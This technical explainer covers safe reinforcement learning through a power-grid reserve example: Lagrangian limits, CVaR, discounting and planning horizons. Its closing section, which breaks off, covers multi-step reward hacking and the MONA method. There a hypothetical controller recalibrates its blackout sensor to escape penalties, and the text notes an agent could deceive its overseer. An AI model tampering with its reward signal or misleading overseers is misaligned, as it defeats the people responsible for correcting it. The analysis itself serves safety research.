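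$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in M} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,m}[R]$$

At 3%, a lean day loses 1.5 units on average and saves 1, so full reserves are better again. But if the engineers could rule out anything above 1.5%, a lean day would lose at most 0.75 units on average, and lean reserves would be better even in the worst case.

### How a multiplier enforces a limit

Most learning algorithms maximise a reward and have no place for a limit. The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty during training. It subtracts λ units for each unit of cost above d:

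$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d)$$

For a fixed multiplier λ, this is an ordinary problem in which each blackout costs λ more than before. After each round of training, the algorithm changes λ by a small multiple k of the excess, without letting it fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + k\,(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] - d)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint. In the grid, a lean day is worth 0.5 − 0.0001λ, which is zero at λ = 5,000. Adding the blackout's own cost of 5,000 gives the break-even penalty of 10,000.

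Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the best multiplier gives the same optimal value as the original problem if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. Keeping full reserves meets the second condition, since it causes no blackouts and the limit is 0.001 a year. The proof also implies that limits and fixed penalties give the same set of trade-offs. But Paternain and colleagues consider limits much easier to specify, because no simple rule connects a penalty with the behaviour it produces.

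Even the right multiplier doesn't fully determine the policy. At λ = 5,000 a lean day is worth exactly zero, so ten lean days a year score the same as 365. If the agent can't count days and sees the same state every morning, it has to randomise, running lean with probability 1 in 36.5 to average ten lean days a year. Kushwaha and colleagues mention randomised policies for problems with several constraints, but the grid needs one even with a single constraint.

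Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that, apart from trivial cases, no reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies as a constraint does. Such a reward can make one chosen policy optimal if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They care about the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

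The tie makes training unstable as well. When λ is slightly below 5,000, the agent runs lean every day and exceeds the limit by 0.0355 blackouts a year. When λ is slightly above 5,000, it keeps full reserves and stays 0.001 below the limit. If the algorithm updates λ once a year, λ rises quickly and falls slowly, and the agent alternates between one lean year and about 35 full ones. The long-run average satisfies the limit, but each lean year exceeds it by a factor of 36. The final policy is either lean or full, depending on when training stops. This calculation also assumes that the algorithm knows the expected number of blackouts. An algorithm that counted real blackouts would usually count none and keep lowering λ.

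*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traced violations during training to this oscillation. It made the multiplier respond to the violation's current size and rate of change as well as its accumulated total. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks for simulated robots, includes a comparison of the common training algorithm PPO with a Lagrangian version. On tasks with a speed limit, the Lagrangian version reduced the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. Navigation tasks with more randomness still produced pronounced oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the multiplier that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, but leaves tests on real robots to future work.

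We can learn little about rare catastrophes from these benchmarks, because they usually allow many small violations. Earlier work on Safety Gym, a predecessor of Safety-Gymnasium, allowed a cost of 25 per episode. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the limit to 0, the Lagrangian methods became unstable and could not reach a reasonable reward. No policy can stay strictly below a limit of 0, so the guarantee of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies, and the update can never lower λ. The grid's limit of 0.001 blackouts a year is much closer to 0 than to 25.

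Designers can combine a constraint with a worst case over a set of models, but they may also lose the guarantee that some multiplier reproduces the constrained optimum. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which no multiplier does. This problem disappears when the set contains only one model.

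For some dangers, the designer may want a limit that holds at every step, such as a minimum distance between cars. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such limits are hard to learn, and that engineers often enforce them with a separate filter that blocks unsafe actions. In the grid, banning any action that could lead to a blackout means holding full reserves every day.

### Why the best policy for CVaR depends on past losses

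Suppose there is a 5% chance of an earthquake just before the first decision of the year. It costs 5,000 units whatever the reserves and doesn't change the weather or the lines. Keeping full reserves all year gives a CVaR of 5,000 at the 95% level, and running lean all year gives about 4,880. The best policy runs lean all year after an earthquake and keeps full reserves otherwise, which gives about 4,818.

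Earthquake years already make up the worst 5% of years. CVaR is an ordinary average over those years, and lean reserves improve that average. In a year without an earthquake, a blackout would add a new bad year to the tail. The agent should therefore behave differently on two mornings when the grid is in the same condition but the losses so far are different.

The plan is also inconsistent over time. An operator who recalculates CVaR for the rest of the year after the earthquake gets 3,285 for lean reserves and 0 for full ones, and abandons the plan. The original calculation also used CVaR at the 95% level, but it included years without an earthquake.

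Dynamic programming, the basis of most reinforcement learning, can't represent such a plan in its ordinary form. It works backwards, calculating the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow, without regard to what came before. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, with a finite horizon and no discounting, this method can exactly optimise only the mean and a family of exponential utilities. Some newer algorithms learn the whole distribution of returns, but this does not let dynamic programming optimise CVaR exactly.

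The established remedy, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, lets the agent observe its losses so far. It relies on another formula for CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-\eta,\,0)\big] \right\}$$

For a fixed threshold η, the agent minimises the expected loss above η, using the current state and the amount it can still lose before reaching η. The designer then searches for the best η. With η = 4,000, for example, an earthquake puts the year's loss permanently above the threshold, because lean reserves can recover at most 365 of the 5,000 units lost. Every further unit then counts in full, so the agent minimises the average loss by keeping reserves lean. Without an earthquake, savings below the threshold don't improve the objective and a blackout counts heavily against it, so the agent keeps full reserves. *Decoupling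 Time and Risk* (2026) describes the running total as the information an agent needs to stay consistent with a goal set at the start.

This version is correct but hard to learn from. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the whole signal arrives at the end of the episode. The recursion also works only for a narrow class of value functions, and starting it from an ordinary bounded estimate gives a value of zero everywhere. Muni and colleagues instead penalize each step by the amount it increases the loss above the threshold. Ignoring discounting, an agent that is 4,000 units below the threshold and loses 5,000 in a blackout receives an immediate penalty of 1,000, then a reward of 1 for each unit it saves afterwards. The recursion then converges from any bounded starting estimate. They round the running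 total to a grid of values and bound the resulting error. A single training run gives policies for every level of α.

Another approach tracks a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the running total. It relies on CVaR being a worst-case average. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains that CVaR equals the average after an imaginary opponent has reweighted the probabilities to do the most harm. At the 95% level, the opponent can multiply any probability by at most 20. In the grid, that raises the daily blackout risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. A lean day then loses 10 units and saves 1, for a net loss of 9 a day, or 3,285 over 365 days.

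Many researchers adopted this approach after 2015, and several papers claimed that it finds the optimal policy. Hau, Delage and colleagues refuted this in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) with a single-decision counterexample. The calculation lets the agent choose its action as if it knew how the opponent had divided the reweighting. A real agent doesn't know this, so the calculated value can be too high and the chosen policy wrong, however finely the designer divides the risk levels. The method is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy, and methods that track the running total don't have this error. Godbout and Durand later found a problem in which no single policy of this kind is best at every starting risk level. They advise training a policy for the level that matters.

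Designers can avoid the dependence on the past by reapplying CVaR at each step. This "nested" CVaR has an ordinary recursion and is consistent over time, but it no longer measures the tail of the total loss. The table compares nested CVaR with the CVaR of the total loss for a grid that always runs lean.

| Length of operation | Expected saving | CVaR of the total loss | Nested daily CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
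| 1 year | 182.5 | 3,285 | 3,285 |
| 100 years | 18,250 | about 3,700 | 328,500 |
| 200 years | 36,500 | about −6,200 (a saving) | 657,000 |

Over 200 years good and bad luck largely cancel out, and even the worst 5% of histories end with a saving. Nested CVaR does not account for this because it multiplies the blackout risk by 20 every day. Muni and colleagues likewise report that nested measures often make agents too cautious. The weakness of the third column is that the better choice depends on the accounting period. Full reserves are better over one year and lean ones over two centuries, so a designer who chooses CVaR must also justify the period.

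These difficulties do not arise in some problems. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026) covers decisions about when to stop, such as when to sell an asset, in which the whole reward comes at the moment of stopping. No losses accumulate beforehand, so the agent does not need to remember them. Most other problems require the running total, but many algorithms in use omit it. Muni and colleagues observe that most methods that adjust the policy directly search only among policies that depend on the current state alone.

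### The case for keeping the average

Expected-utility theorists would object to both the limit and CVaR. They think the designer should express all risk aversion in the utility of outcomes and then maximise average utility. If people find a blackout worse than a loss of 5,000 units, 5,000 is too low. If they think two blackouts in a year are more than twice as bad as one, utility should fall faster as losses grow. Once the utility includes all this, a separate allowance for risk would count the same harm twice.

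This view is supported by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the average of some utility function. One condition, independence, is that a person who prefers A to B should also prefer a 5% chance of A to a 5% chance of B when the other 95% is the same. Choosing by CVaR violates this condition in the earthquake example. Given an earthquake, full reserves have the better CVaR, at 5,000 against 8,285 for lean reserves. If each option is combined with a 95% chance of a year without losses, lean reserves become better, at 4,818 against 5,000 for full reserves. An operator who chooses this way may pay to set up a plan and then pay again to cancel it.

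Training each controller on its own yearly CVaR can also forgo savings across a group of grids. If a company runs 200 separate grids this way, all 200 controllers choose full reserves, and the company forgoes 36,500 units a year on average. If blackouts on different grids are independent, one lean year across all 200 grids is equivalent to the 200 lean years in the table, and even the company's worst 5% of years end with a saving. This argument fails if one storm can bring down many grids at once, but then the company should calculate that joint risk directly.

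Utilities can express strong caution. The most common choice in this field is the exponential utility, which assigns a random return R the value

$$-\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\kappa R}\big]$$

where a larger κ means more risk aversion. For small κ, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, explain, this is roughly the mean minus κ/2 times the variance. In the grid, full reserves become better once κ exceeds about 0.00025. A person with that much risk aversion would pay about 3,240 units to escape an even chance of losing 5,000. Without discounting, the answer is the same for a day, a year or two centuries, and an earthquake doesn't change it.

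A designer usually can't put such a utility into the reward for each step. Skalse and Abate proved that if a utility is a nonlinear function of the total return, no reward based only on the current state and action can reproduce its ranking of policies. The learner needs either a record of the running total or a special recursion, which exists for exponential utility. Even for exponential utility, *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) reports finding no earlier table-based learning algorithm that reaches the best stationary policy (one that doesn't change over time) in discounted problems.

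### The case for limits and tail measures

The expected-utility argument assumes that the designer knows how bad each outcome is and how likely. People who can't agree on the price of a death may still agree to limit blackouts to one in 1,000 years, or 0.1% a year. A penalty derived from that rate would have to rise with the daily saving, but the limit allows ten lean days however much they save. A defender of expected utility would object that ten lean days are far too few if each saves 1,000 units. That objection is convincing when the same people receive the savings and suffer the blackouts, but weaker when a company keeps the savings and residents suffer the blackouts, because an average subtracts one group's losses from another's gains.

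Tail measures protect against errors in the probabilities. CVaR at the 95% level is the worst average that can result from multiplying the probabilities of outcomes by up to 20, so it protects an engineer who underestimates the probability of a blackout by up to that factor. In the grid example, lean reserves are no better than full ones if the true probability is twice the estimate. Expected-utility theorists reply that the designer should average over the possible models. If storm failure probabilities of 1% and 3% are equally likely, the average is 2%, and lean and full reserves tie. Opponents of averaging answer that nobody knows the models are equally likely, so the decision depends on a guess.

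*Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) applies CVaR to the uncertainty about the model, as a compromise between the average over all models and the worst case. Raising the CVaR level moves the objective gradually from the average to the worst case. With two equally likely models, any level from 50% upwards gives the worst case. The designer still has to choose the models and their weights, but a remote possibility counts for less than a likely one, whereas a pure worst-case objective treats them the same.

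None of this protects against a catastrophe the model omits. Godbout and Durand note that CVaR's reweighting affects only events that already have some probability, and a probability of zero multiplied by 20 is still zero. Optimizing for the worst case over a set of models helps only if at least one of them includes the catastrophe.

When the costs and probabilities are reliable and the same people bear the gains and losses, the expected-utility argument is hard to rebut, and the grid in this example should run with little reserve. Limits and tail measures are worth using when the numbers are doubtful or the people at risk never agreed to the trade. Current practice relies mainly on limits, usually on expected cost, which is itself an average. A limit on expected damage can't distinguish frequent small repairs from one rare, ruinous event with the same expected cost. *Risk-Averse Constrained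 Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) therefore extends constrained learning to tail measures. It applies them to the rewards of individual steps, so a severe loss far in the future counts for more than it would under ordinary discounting if the measure covers a small enough share of the worst outcomes.

### Losses with no finite average

So far every blackout has had the same cost. Suppose instead that a blackout costs at least 1,000 units, and that the chance of it costing more than x is 1,000/x. Half of all blackouts then cost less than 2,000 units, but one in a thousand costs more than a million. The average cost is infinite because costs have no upper limit and each tenfold extension of their range adds about 2,300 units to the average.

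With a maximum possible cost M, the average is finite:

$$1{,}000 \times \left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{1{,}000}\right)$$

Lean reserves are better on average if this is below 10,000, which requires M to be below about 8.1 million units, or $81 billion at $10,000 a unit. The right policy therefore depends on whether the worst imaginable blackout costs more or less than $81 billion, and we can't tell which from records of ordinary blackouts.

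Statisticians describe such tails by a shape parameter ξ. For large losses, the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−1/ξ), and the average is finite only if ξ is below 1. In the example ξ is exactly 1, so the average is infinite. CVaR is also an average, so it is infinite too, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin's CVaR formula likewise requires ξ to be below 1. A limit on the probability of a blackout still works, because it doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

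The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known argument about such losses in 2009, in the debate over climate change. He assumed that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without bound as people approach destitution, and that society must estimate from limited data how widely future consumption may vary. When society averages over the possible answers, the probability of a loss falls too slowly with its size to offset the growing harm. The expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is then infinite. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the result. He argued that any finite answer depends on a bound that the analyst places on the worst case, and that conventional cost-benefit analysis hides this dependence. He didn't conclude that society should spend everything on protection.

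William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem needs very special assumptions. Under them, society would pay almost anything to remove a minute chance of losing all consumption, but people don't behave that way towards asteroids. Robert Pindyck objected to the assumption that the value of consumption is unbounded. If that value has a ceiling, a fat tail alone need not justify drastic measures, and a thinner tail can sometimes justify stronger ones. An infinite value for the first guaranteed unit of consumption also doesn't make every later unit infinitely valuable, because once some consumption is certain, people can no longer fall to zero.

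These replies remove the infinity but leave much of Weitzman's practical point intact, since someone still has to choose the ceiling. In reinforcement learning, the reward sets it. The guarantees of Paternain and colleagues and of Muni and colleagues require bounded rewards, and any penalty a designer specifies is finite. The agent keeps low reserves if the designer enters a typical blackout cost of 2,000 units, but full reserves if the designer enters about 10,200 units, the average cost under a ceiling of $100 billion.

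## Setting the horizon and the discount factor

In the grid example so far, each blackout has struck on the same day as the decision that caused it, so the discount factor has made no difference. Now suppose that a storm on a lean day has a 1% chance of overloading a transformer, which fails exactly 365 days later and causes a blackout that costs 50,000 units. A lean day still saves 1 unit and causes an average loss of 5, but the loss arrives a year after the saving.

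### How discounting hides delayed harm

An agent with discount factor γ multiplies a cost that is 365 days away by γ^365, so it values a lean day at

$$1 - 5\gamma^{365}$$

| Discount factor per day | Effective horizon (days) | Weight of a cost 365 days away | Discounted loss per lean day | Value of a lean day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.6% | 0.13 | +0.87 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 16% | 0.80 | +0.20 |
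| 0.9956 | 227 | 20% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 69% | 3.47 | −2.47 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 96% | 4.82 | −3.82 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent keeps lean reserves every day, even when it has the exact costs and probabilities. More data would not change this policy, because the policy is already optimal for the discounted sum, which is the wrong objective. The agent switches to full reserves when γ reaches about 0.9956, an effective horizon of 227 days.

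That horizon is shorter than the 365-day delay because the effective horizon is only a rule of thumb. A loss exactly one effective horizon away still counts for about 37% of its size, and a loss three horizons away counts for 5%. If the delayed loss is k times the immediate gain and arrives D steps later, the agent avoids the loss once its effective horizon exceeds roughly D/ln k. The necessary horizon therefore grows as the expected loss gets closer in size to the gain, and with an expected loss of 1.5 units per lean day instead of 5, it would be about 900 days.

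A daily discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to an interest rate of about 3,800% a year. For a rate of 5% a year, the daily factor would have to be about 0.99987. The length of a step matters just as much as the discount factor. Changing a controller from daily to hourly decisions while leaving γ at 0.999 cuts the effective horizon from 1,000 days to 42.

The designer could keep γ = 0.99 and multiply the penalty by 39 to cancel the discount. This is correct only for a delay of exactly 365 days, and the agent would receive a penalty 39 times too large for a blackout on the day of the storm. If inspectors can find an overloaded transformer right after the storm, it is better to apply the 50,000-unit penalty that day, which removes the delay from the reward.

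Above 0.9956, the exact discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. This is an instance of a general theorem that David Blackwell published in 1962. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem as saying that some policy is optimal at a discount factor γ* and at every higher one. The theorem applies to problems with finitely many states and actions. It guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't locate it, and the threshold can lie very close to 1. If the expected loss per lean day were 1.01 units, the agent would choose full reserves only once its effective horizon reached about 36,700 days, or a century.

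### The discount factor as a chance of survival

One justification for discounting, set out by Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, is that the agent may not survive to collect later rewards. Suppose an agent doesn't discount but survives each step only with probability γ. Its chance of surviving t steps is γ^t, so a reward r_t at step t adds γ^t r_t to its expected total. The reward adds the same amount to the discounted total of an agent that is certain to survive and has discount factor γ. The two agents therefore assign the same value to every policy.

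On this reading, a daily discount factor of 0.99 means that the grid controller has a 1% chance each day of shutting down permanently and a 2.6% chance of lasting a year, which few operators believe about their grid. The reading also assumes that the harm ends when the agent does. If the company sells the grid after six months, the transformer will still fail and cut off the residents' power, so society has no reason to discount the blackout because of the sale.

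Exponential discounting further assumes a known, constant risk. Fedus and colleagues show that uncertainty about the risk changes the shape of the discount. If the rate of shutdown per step follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of surviving t steps is

$$\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is a hyperbolic discount, which falls quickly at first and slowly later. With k = 0.01, a cost 365 days away has a weight of 21.5%, compared with 2.6% under a known rate of 1% a day. The expected loss from a lean day becomes 1.08 units, so keeping full reserves is narrowly better. The average shutdown rate is the same in both calculations, but cases with a low rate are the most likely to reach a distant day, and they keep the average weight on that day up.

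Fedus and colleagues tested this in a small problem in which an agent chooses one of several paths. Path i is i² steps long and gives a reward of i at the end, and in each episode the agent faces a risk of dying that it can't observe. When the agent's assumptions about the risk were correct, the hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried. When the true risks followed a uniform distribution, the errors were much closer, at 0.235 and 0.266. On a set of Atari games, agents that acted on hyperbolic values did no better than agents that learned values for many discount factors and acted on one of them. The hyperbolic form is useful when the risk is uncertain and the agent must choose between near and distant rewards.

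In both versions the risk is the same in every state and for every action. Fedus and colleagues draw it once at the start of an episode, and the agent cannot change it. The choice of reserves, however, determines the risk of a blackout. Suppose a working grid is worth 20 units a day, lean reserves add 1, and a blackout on the day of the storm shuts the grid down for good. The grid also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of closing for unrelated reasons.

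| How the designer models the blackout risk | Value of always lean | Value of always full | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| as a state that only lean days can lead to, with γ = 0.999 | 19,093 | 20,000 | full |
| inside γ, lowered to 0.9989 for both policies | 19,093 | 18,183 | lean |

The second designer uses the right blackout risk for a lean grid but applies the same risk to a grid with full reserves, so the agent gains nothing from caution. Only risks that the agent can't control belong in γ. A risk that the policy can change has to be modeled as a transition to a state, here a dead grid, with a probability that depends on the action.

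### Costs that fall after the end of an episode

An undiscounted agent can also ignore delayed harm if its episodes are too short. In a 365-day training episode, the blackout from the first lean day would come on day 366, so no damage enters the return, however large the penalty.

Longer episodes only partly help. In a 730-day episode, an agent that can see the date keeps full reserves for the first 365 days and runs lean for the last 365, because the resulting losses come after the episode ends. If the agent can't see the date and must choose one action for the whole episode, lean reserves still earn more reward in any episode of up to 456 days. The designer can correct this by subtracting an estimate of the outstanding damage from the last day's reward, so that a transformer due to fail counts as a loss before it fails.

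Operators who make a new plan every day face another form of the same problem. A 365-day plan calls for lean reserves, because the damage from today's choice falls one day after the plan ends. Every later plan will have the same flaw. A 366-day plan includes that damage, so its decision for today is correct. Its decision for tomorrow is still wrong, but the operators will replace the plan before they act on it.

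*How long is long enough?* (2024) defines this idea exactly for energy storage scheduling. A planning horizon is a "forecast horizon" if the best decisions for the first part of the plan, such as the next 24 hours, are also best in the infinite-horizon problem, whatever prices follow after the plan ends. Any longer horizon is then also a forecast horizon. For today's choice of reserves, the shortest forecast horizon is 366 days.

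*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) offers a more empirical criterion. It uses "effective planning horizon" to mean the plan length beyond which further knowledge of the future adds no profit, rather than 1/(1−γ). This is a sensible measure for battery trading, but it can mislead when applied to rare catastrophes. If ten years of grid records contain no blackout, planning more than a day or two ahead adds no profit on those records, so an analyst would conclude that a very short horizon is enough.

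### Why a shorter horizon can train a better policy

All this favors a discount factor close to 1, but engineers often deliberately train with a lower one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza et al., 2015) explains why this can work. It distinguishes two discount factors. The evaluation discount γ_eval is part of the problem and represents how much the future matters. The guidance discount γ is a setting of the planning algorithm that the designer can choose freely. The planner uses γ to find a policy, and the designer then judges that policy by γ_eval.

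In their analysis the agent knows the rewards and estimates the transition probabilities from n samples of every action in every state. It then plans as if the estimated model were true. The planning loss is the value it gives up, compared with the best policy, in the state where that difference is largest. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then with probability at least 1 − δ this loss is at most

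$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at discount γ under some set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it is 900 R_max for γ_eval = 0.999 and γ = 0.99, and zero when the two discounts are equal. The second term is the loss from planning with a faulty model, and it grows with the square of the guidance horizon. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by at least 100, and the designer would need at least 10,000 times as much data to reverse that increase.

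The number of policies that could be optimal also grows with γ. At γ = 0 the agent takes the highest immediate reward, so barring ties only one policy can be optimal. As γ approaches 1, that number rises to at least |A|^(|S|−2), which for 10 states and 2 actions is 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. With more policies to choose from, the planner is more likely to overfit, picking one that looks good only because of errors in the estimated model.

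Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems of that size, with γ_eval = 0.99 and between 5 and 50 short records of experience. The loss fell as the guidance discount rose, reached a minimum well below 0.99 and then rose again. More data moved the minimum to a higher discount. Jiang and colleagues also found the same pattern with a planner that searches a tree of simulated futures, where the best search depth increased with the number of simulations. Khetarpal and colleagues later reproduced the result on a similar problem and found that good prior knowledge from related tasks has the same effect as more data. They suggest raising γ slowly as knowledge accumulates.

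Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed what a lower discount does inside temporal-difference learning. It has exactly the same effect as keeping the evaluation discount and adding a penalty λV(s)² on the estimated value of each state in the data, where λ = (γ_eval − γ)/(2γ). One also has to multiply the rewards by γ_eval/γ and the step size α by γ/γ_eval. For a table of values the update is then

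$$\alpha\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}}{\gamma}r + \gamma_{\text{eval}}V(s') - (1+2\lambda)V(s)\right] = \alpha\,[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,]$$

because 1 + 2λ = γ_eval/γ. The penalty pulls estimates towards zero and so dampens errors that come from a few odd samples. Such a penalty is a regulariser, a standard remedy for overfitting.

The equivalent penalty acts on a state only when that state appears in the data, so it is weak for rare states and absent for states the agent has never visited. A power grid with an overloaded transformer is in a rare state. Shortening the horizon does little to stabilize the estimate of that state's value, but still applies the full discount to the coming blackout. In experiments on small random grid worlds, Amit and colleagues confirmed that a lower discount factor helps most when data are few and spread evenly over the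 states. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters worked about as well in these small problems. A designer can therefore reduce overfitting without shortening the horizon, although this penalty also shrinks large estimates, including the estimate of a large loss.

The loss from planning with a short horizon depends on the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identify features of the rewards and transitions that keep this loss small when the model is accurate. The random problems in the 2015 experiments were well suited to short horizons, because their average rewards lay between 0 and 1 and they contained no rare loss that came hundreds of steps after its cause. The experiments therefore support shorter horizons for ordinary performance, but they did not test whether the resulting policies avoid delayed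 catastrophes. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may help especially when the agent sees only part of the state. An agent that cannot see transformer damage is in this situation, but a short horizon would also make it ignore that damage.

Recent systems that plan with learned neural models work best with very short horizons. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon on four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, return on three of the four tasks was between 8.8% and 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of 6. These planners replan after every real observation, so they rarely need accurate predictions far ahead. A horizon of 6 or 20 steps would be too short to be useful for a grid whose damage appears after 365 steps.

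Better one-step accuracy in a model does not always justify a longer horizon. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned model on a navigation task, and the version with the best one-step predictions was the worst for long-horizon planning. With only three versions and one task, this is just a counterexample. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) lets the agent learn how fast errors build up around each state and plan further ahead where the model is reliable. This made learning more efficient, but a model built from ordinary records is likely to be unreliable near a catastrophe, so the agent would look ahead least there.

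### Long tasks trained at high and low discounts

Agents that learn directly from experience, without a model, also tend to train badly at high discount factors. In *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks*, Li, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots on tasks of up to 2,000 steps. In one task the robot must visit 15 zones. In a harder version each zone has its own deadline, and the episode ends as soon as the robot misses a deadline. The designers' goal was to maximize the undiscounted return, and the robot could see how much time remained.

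Standard PPO did worse without discounting than at γ = 0.99 on all three tasks in the study, even though the researchers scored both by undiscounted return. The sum of 2,000 undiscounted rewards varies greatly between episodes, which made the agent's value estimates unstable. Discounting at 0.99 kept the variation small, but it also reduced a reward 1,000 steps away to 0.00004 of its size.

The discounted agents therefore learned reliably but mostly ignored the deadlines. In one layout, two zones were about to expire at the start. Agents trained at γ = 0.99 always went to the nearest zone first, and most soon failed. Li and colleagues then changed PPO so that it also learns how much the return from each state varies, and makes smaller corrections where it varies a lot. Agents trained this way without discounting went straight to the two urgent zones. A third method used a hand-designed hierarchy,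 in which an upper level chooses the next zone without discounting and a lower level steers the robot there.

| Method, on the task with deadlines | Discount in training | Score at γ = 0.99 | Undiscounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.99 | 1.12 | 14.15 |
| PPO with learned variance | 1 | 0.67 | 16.19 |
| Hierarchy | 1, at the upper level | 0.91 | 21.95 |

Standard PPO ranks first when agents are scored with a discount of 0.99, but last when they are scored without discounting. A designer who monitors training through the discounted return would choose the agent that misses deadlines. The designer should therefore score all candidates with the same evaluation discount, chosen for the problem, whatever discount each was trained with. In the grid, one could train controllers at 0.99, 0.995 and 0.999 and compare them all at 0.9999.

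The data for that comparison must include some delayed blackouts. Jiang and colleagues found that cross-validation, in which the designer holds back part of the data to test each setting, chose good guidance discounts in their random problems. If neither part of the grid's data contains a blackout, lean reserves will score well in cross-validation at any discount.

Both successful methods have drawbacks for rare catastrophes. The modified PPO may learn most slowly about states that could lead to a blackout, because the returns from those states are highly variable. The hierarchy works because its upper level makes far fewer decisions. If the grid controller set its reserves once a month, a blackout a year away would be only 12 steps ahead and would keep 89% of its weight even at γ = 0.99 per step. But the upper level in the robot task relied on the researchers' knowledge of the zones, and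 none of the general-purpose hierarchies that Li and colleagues tried gave a similar benefit.

### Optimising one step at a time

A long horizon also gives the agent time to set up a way to cheat its reward function. Suppose that on its first day, while engineers are still installing the equipment, the grid controller can recalibrate the sensor that records blackouts. Doing so lowers its reward by 10 units, but blackouts never affect the reward afterwards. The table shows the total discounted reward of three plans.

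| Discount factor | Always lean | Always full | Recalibrate, then always lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | −9 |
| 0.99 | +87 | 0 | +90 |
| 0.999 | −2,470 | 0 | +990 |

No discount factor makes this agent choose full reserves. Below about 0.9895, it runs lean and ignores the damage. Above that, the damage matters enough to make tampering worthwhile.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this problem. They call it multi-step reward hacking, meaning that the agent gets a high reward for an undesired strategy in which at least two steps are necessary and neither is enough alone. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training optimises each action for its own step only, as if γ were 0. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging, before the results are known, how useful the action will be later. The policy maximises

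$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't appear in the sum.

In the grid, an overseer who knows about the transformers would subtract 5 units for a lean day. Running lean then scores 1 − 5 = −4, and recalibrating the sensor and running lean scores −14, because the overseer expects the same damage whatever the sensor records. Full reserves score 0, so the agent keeps full reserves. An overseer who doesn't know about the transformers would subtract nothing, and the agent would run lean. The forecast doesn't have to be exact, because any estimate above 1 unit, a fifth of the true loss, is enough to make the agent keep full reserves.

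The paper's theorem is about which quantities an agent has an incentive to control, meaning those that its action can influence and that influence its objective. For an ordinary agent, these include every later state and reward in the episode. A MONA agent has this incentive only for the current state, the immediate reward and the current approval, because its objective excludes later rewards. It can still gain by deceiving the overseer about the present action. The theorem guarantees that training doesn't reward setting up multi-step hacks, but not that the trained policy is free of them.

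Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments they built to make such hacks possible. In each language-model task, both methods used the same rewards.

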